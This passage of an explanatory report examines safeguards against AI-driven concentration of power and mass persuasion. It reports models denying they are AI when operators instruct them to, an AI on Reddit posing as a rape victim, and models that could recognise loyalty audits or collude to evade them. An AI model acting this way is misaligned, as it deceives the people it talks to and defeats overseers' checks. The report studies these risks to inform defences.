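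Hadshar is less confident that institutions will keep up. Today's checks and balances developed over centuries to deal with people working at human speed, and she doubts they will automatically work against someone with a vast AI workforce. People might also be too busy with more obvious problems, such as unemployment or the threat of war, to notice that power is shifting.

The Australian Medicare breach illustrates her concern on a small scale, since the prime minister's office found out about it only three months later.

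Slow institutions delay only the people who need their cooperation. A company that wants AI to run hospitals has to win over doctors, regulators and insurers, so Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies well to that case. The head of an AI company who secretly changes how its next model behaves may need only a few engineers, or none if AI does the engineering. In that case, slow courts and parliaments give him more time.

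Some remedies also move power from one group to another instead of spreading it. Hadshar's example is audits that check whether a model is secretly loyal to someone. These would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they could also prevent a well-meaning company from building in a secret way to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them. Government oversight of AI companies has a similar drawback because it gives officials more control over the technology.

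She is more enthusiastic about measures that help against several dangers at once, such as openness about what AI companies and governments are doing, wider access to computing power, and rules for how governments buy AI. She also supports "law-following AI", a proposal to train government AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This would give a robot army one of the most valuable qualities of human soldiers, the ability to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. It would not help if the government first changed the law, or if whoever trained the system removed the restriction.

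Competition between countries can also limit how long a regime lasts. Hadshar points out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A government that dominated the whole world would have no such rivals, so it might last much longer. She doubts that any regime could last forever, but thinks ten or a hundred years would be bad enough.

### Do labels protect people?

One common proposal is to make companies label AI-written text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. A label told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no label.

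Labeling messages as AI-written made little difference to how persuasive they were, even though almost 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the gap between the AI label and no label was only 0.1 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. Among older people, however, messages labeled as AI-written moved opinions about 3 points less than those labeled as human-written.

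Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views, and their label, "expert AI model", is flattering. Attitudes to AI may also have changed since they ran the study in July 2024. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes mixed results, including an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI. But people who call an argument weak may still change their minds after reading it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in people's views. Labels could even backfire in conversation, since Tomaino found that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

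AI labels should be more useful against false identities than against arguments. In the secret experiment on Reddit, the AI posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. A reader who saw the label would know that those life stories were invented, even if the argument still seemed convincing.

### Will an AI admit what it is?

The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act require AI systems to identify themselves, but *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) finds gaps in the usual methods. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can leave out the label. Hidden watermarks require many companies to cooperate, and people can't reliably use them during a phone call to check whether the caller is human. The paper therefore proposes that developers train models to admit that they are AI whenever a user asks directly. A model could still play a character, such as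 a maths tutor, as long as it answered that question truthfully.

*RealityTest* (2026), by researchers at AISI, tested how often models do this. It first gave 784 people from 49 countries situations in which they might be talking to a human or an AI, and asked what they would say to find out which. Only 31% of the responses asked directly. Others asked personal questions such as "Are you married?" or requested a video call. People were less likely to ask directly in dating situations, probably because the question could offend a real person.

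The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. Models also disclosed less often in scam scenarios than in customer service, even though none of the instructions mentioned disclosure.

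Instructions from the operator could remove most of this honesty. When the researchers added one sentence telling the three best text models and the three best speech models never to say they were AI, their disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% when it had no role to play to less than 5%.

Asking "Are you an AI?" works best when the operator has no reason to hide the answer. Scammers and covert campaigners would instruct the model to hide it. Developers could train their models to ignore such instructions, as Gausen and colleagues recommend, but operators could then switch to a freely available model and remove that training.

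### Detecting swarms and slowing AI down

Because AI swarms can evade software that looks for identical posts, Schroeder and colleagues propose several further defences:

- Detectors would run constantly and look for less obvious signs of coordination, such as groups of accounts whose opinions shift together.
- Researchers would build simulated swarms and use them to test the detectors before each election.
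- Optional "AI shields" in people's browsers would mark posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them.
- Clearly marked AI agents, under human supervision, would reply with accurate information where detectors had found manipulation.
- An observatory backed by the United Nations would confirm incidents and publish them in a searchable database.

Schroeder and colleagues did not test any of these. Even a good detector could flag mostly real users, because they greatly outnumber fake ones. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, and 5,000 of them belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 4,500 fakes and almost 100,000 real people. Only about 4% of the flagged accounts would be fake. The platform could use the results to choose which accounts to investigate, but not to delete accounts automatically.

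Platforms could instead ask users to prove that they are human. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger proof of identity but warn that millions of people have no official documents, that collecting fingerprints or face scans threatens privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They prioritize regulating companies that sell fake followers and influence campaigns. This seems more practical than judging every post, although it would not stop a government that runs its own swarm. Warning the public about swarms may also lead people to distrust real users.

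Limiting how fast and how much an AI can write is the only measure discussed here that removed AI's advantage in an experiment, though Hackenburg and colleagues ran the experiment to explain that advantage, not to test a policy. Even under such a limit, a campaign could still hold thousands of conversations at once. The limit would also inconvenience people who want quick answers to everyday questions, so a regulator would probably have to apply it only to political campaigning and define what counts as campaigning.

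### What companies and the EU have promised

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The new version tracked only risks that met certain criteria, including that the harm would be severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

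This reasoning works for a single conversation, because most of the conversation's effect fades within months. It works less well for lasting control, which could build up slowly from many small influences, none of them severe or immediate. The limits on campaigning also apply to OpenAI's customers but not to OpenAI itself.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Because the framework treats manipulation as misuse, it is better suited to stopping a dangerous customer than to keeping the company from slanting its own model.

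The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code's description of manipulation includes attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it covers an AI that misleads one politician. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. OpenAI signed, and so agreed to assess a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

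These commitments are only as reliable as the tests they depend on. A developer can measure how persuasive a model is in a 14-minute conversation with a stranger, but it is harder to measure what the model could do after advising a minister for two years.

### Which safeguards restrain whom?

A safeguard gives little protection against anyone who can switch it off. The owner of an AI system can change its instructions, its training and its speed limits, so only people outside the company can reliably restrain the owner. Safeguards inside the company protect better against a misaligned system, because it doesn't control the software and staff around it unless it hacks the software or wins over the staff.

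| Safeguard | Against a misaligned system | Against a human owner |
|---|---|---|
| AI from a rival supplier | Helps unless the systems collude | Helps if it can reach the same people |
| Courts, elections and competition law | Help if people notice in time and can still shut the system down | The main protection, while judges and election officials remain independent |
| Independent audits for hidden aims or loyalties | Help unless the model recognises the audit | Help unless the owner changes the model afterwards |
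| Training AI to refuse illegal orders | Unreliable, because training has already failed to give the system the right aims | Helps against a customer, such as a government, but not against a developer who can retrain the model |
| Detection of fake accounts | Helps if the system uses them | Helps unless the owner also runs the platform |
| Speed and length limits | Help a little, if separate software enforces them | Fail, because the owner can remove them |
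| Labels and disclosure | Reveal false identities but barely weaken arguments | The same, and the owner can often remove them |

Labels and disclosure therefore do little against either. They would do nothing about a trusted AI adviser, because its users already know that it is an AI.

Plain prohibitions may also help against today's systems, as they did with Claude Mythos 5, but they are no use against an owner who writes the system's instructions.
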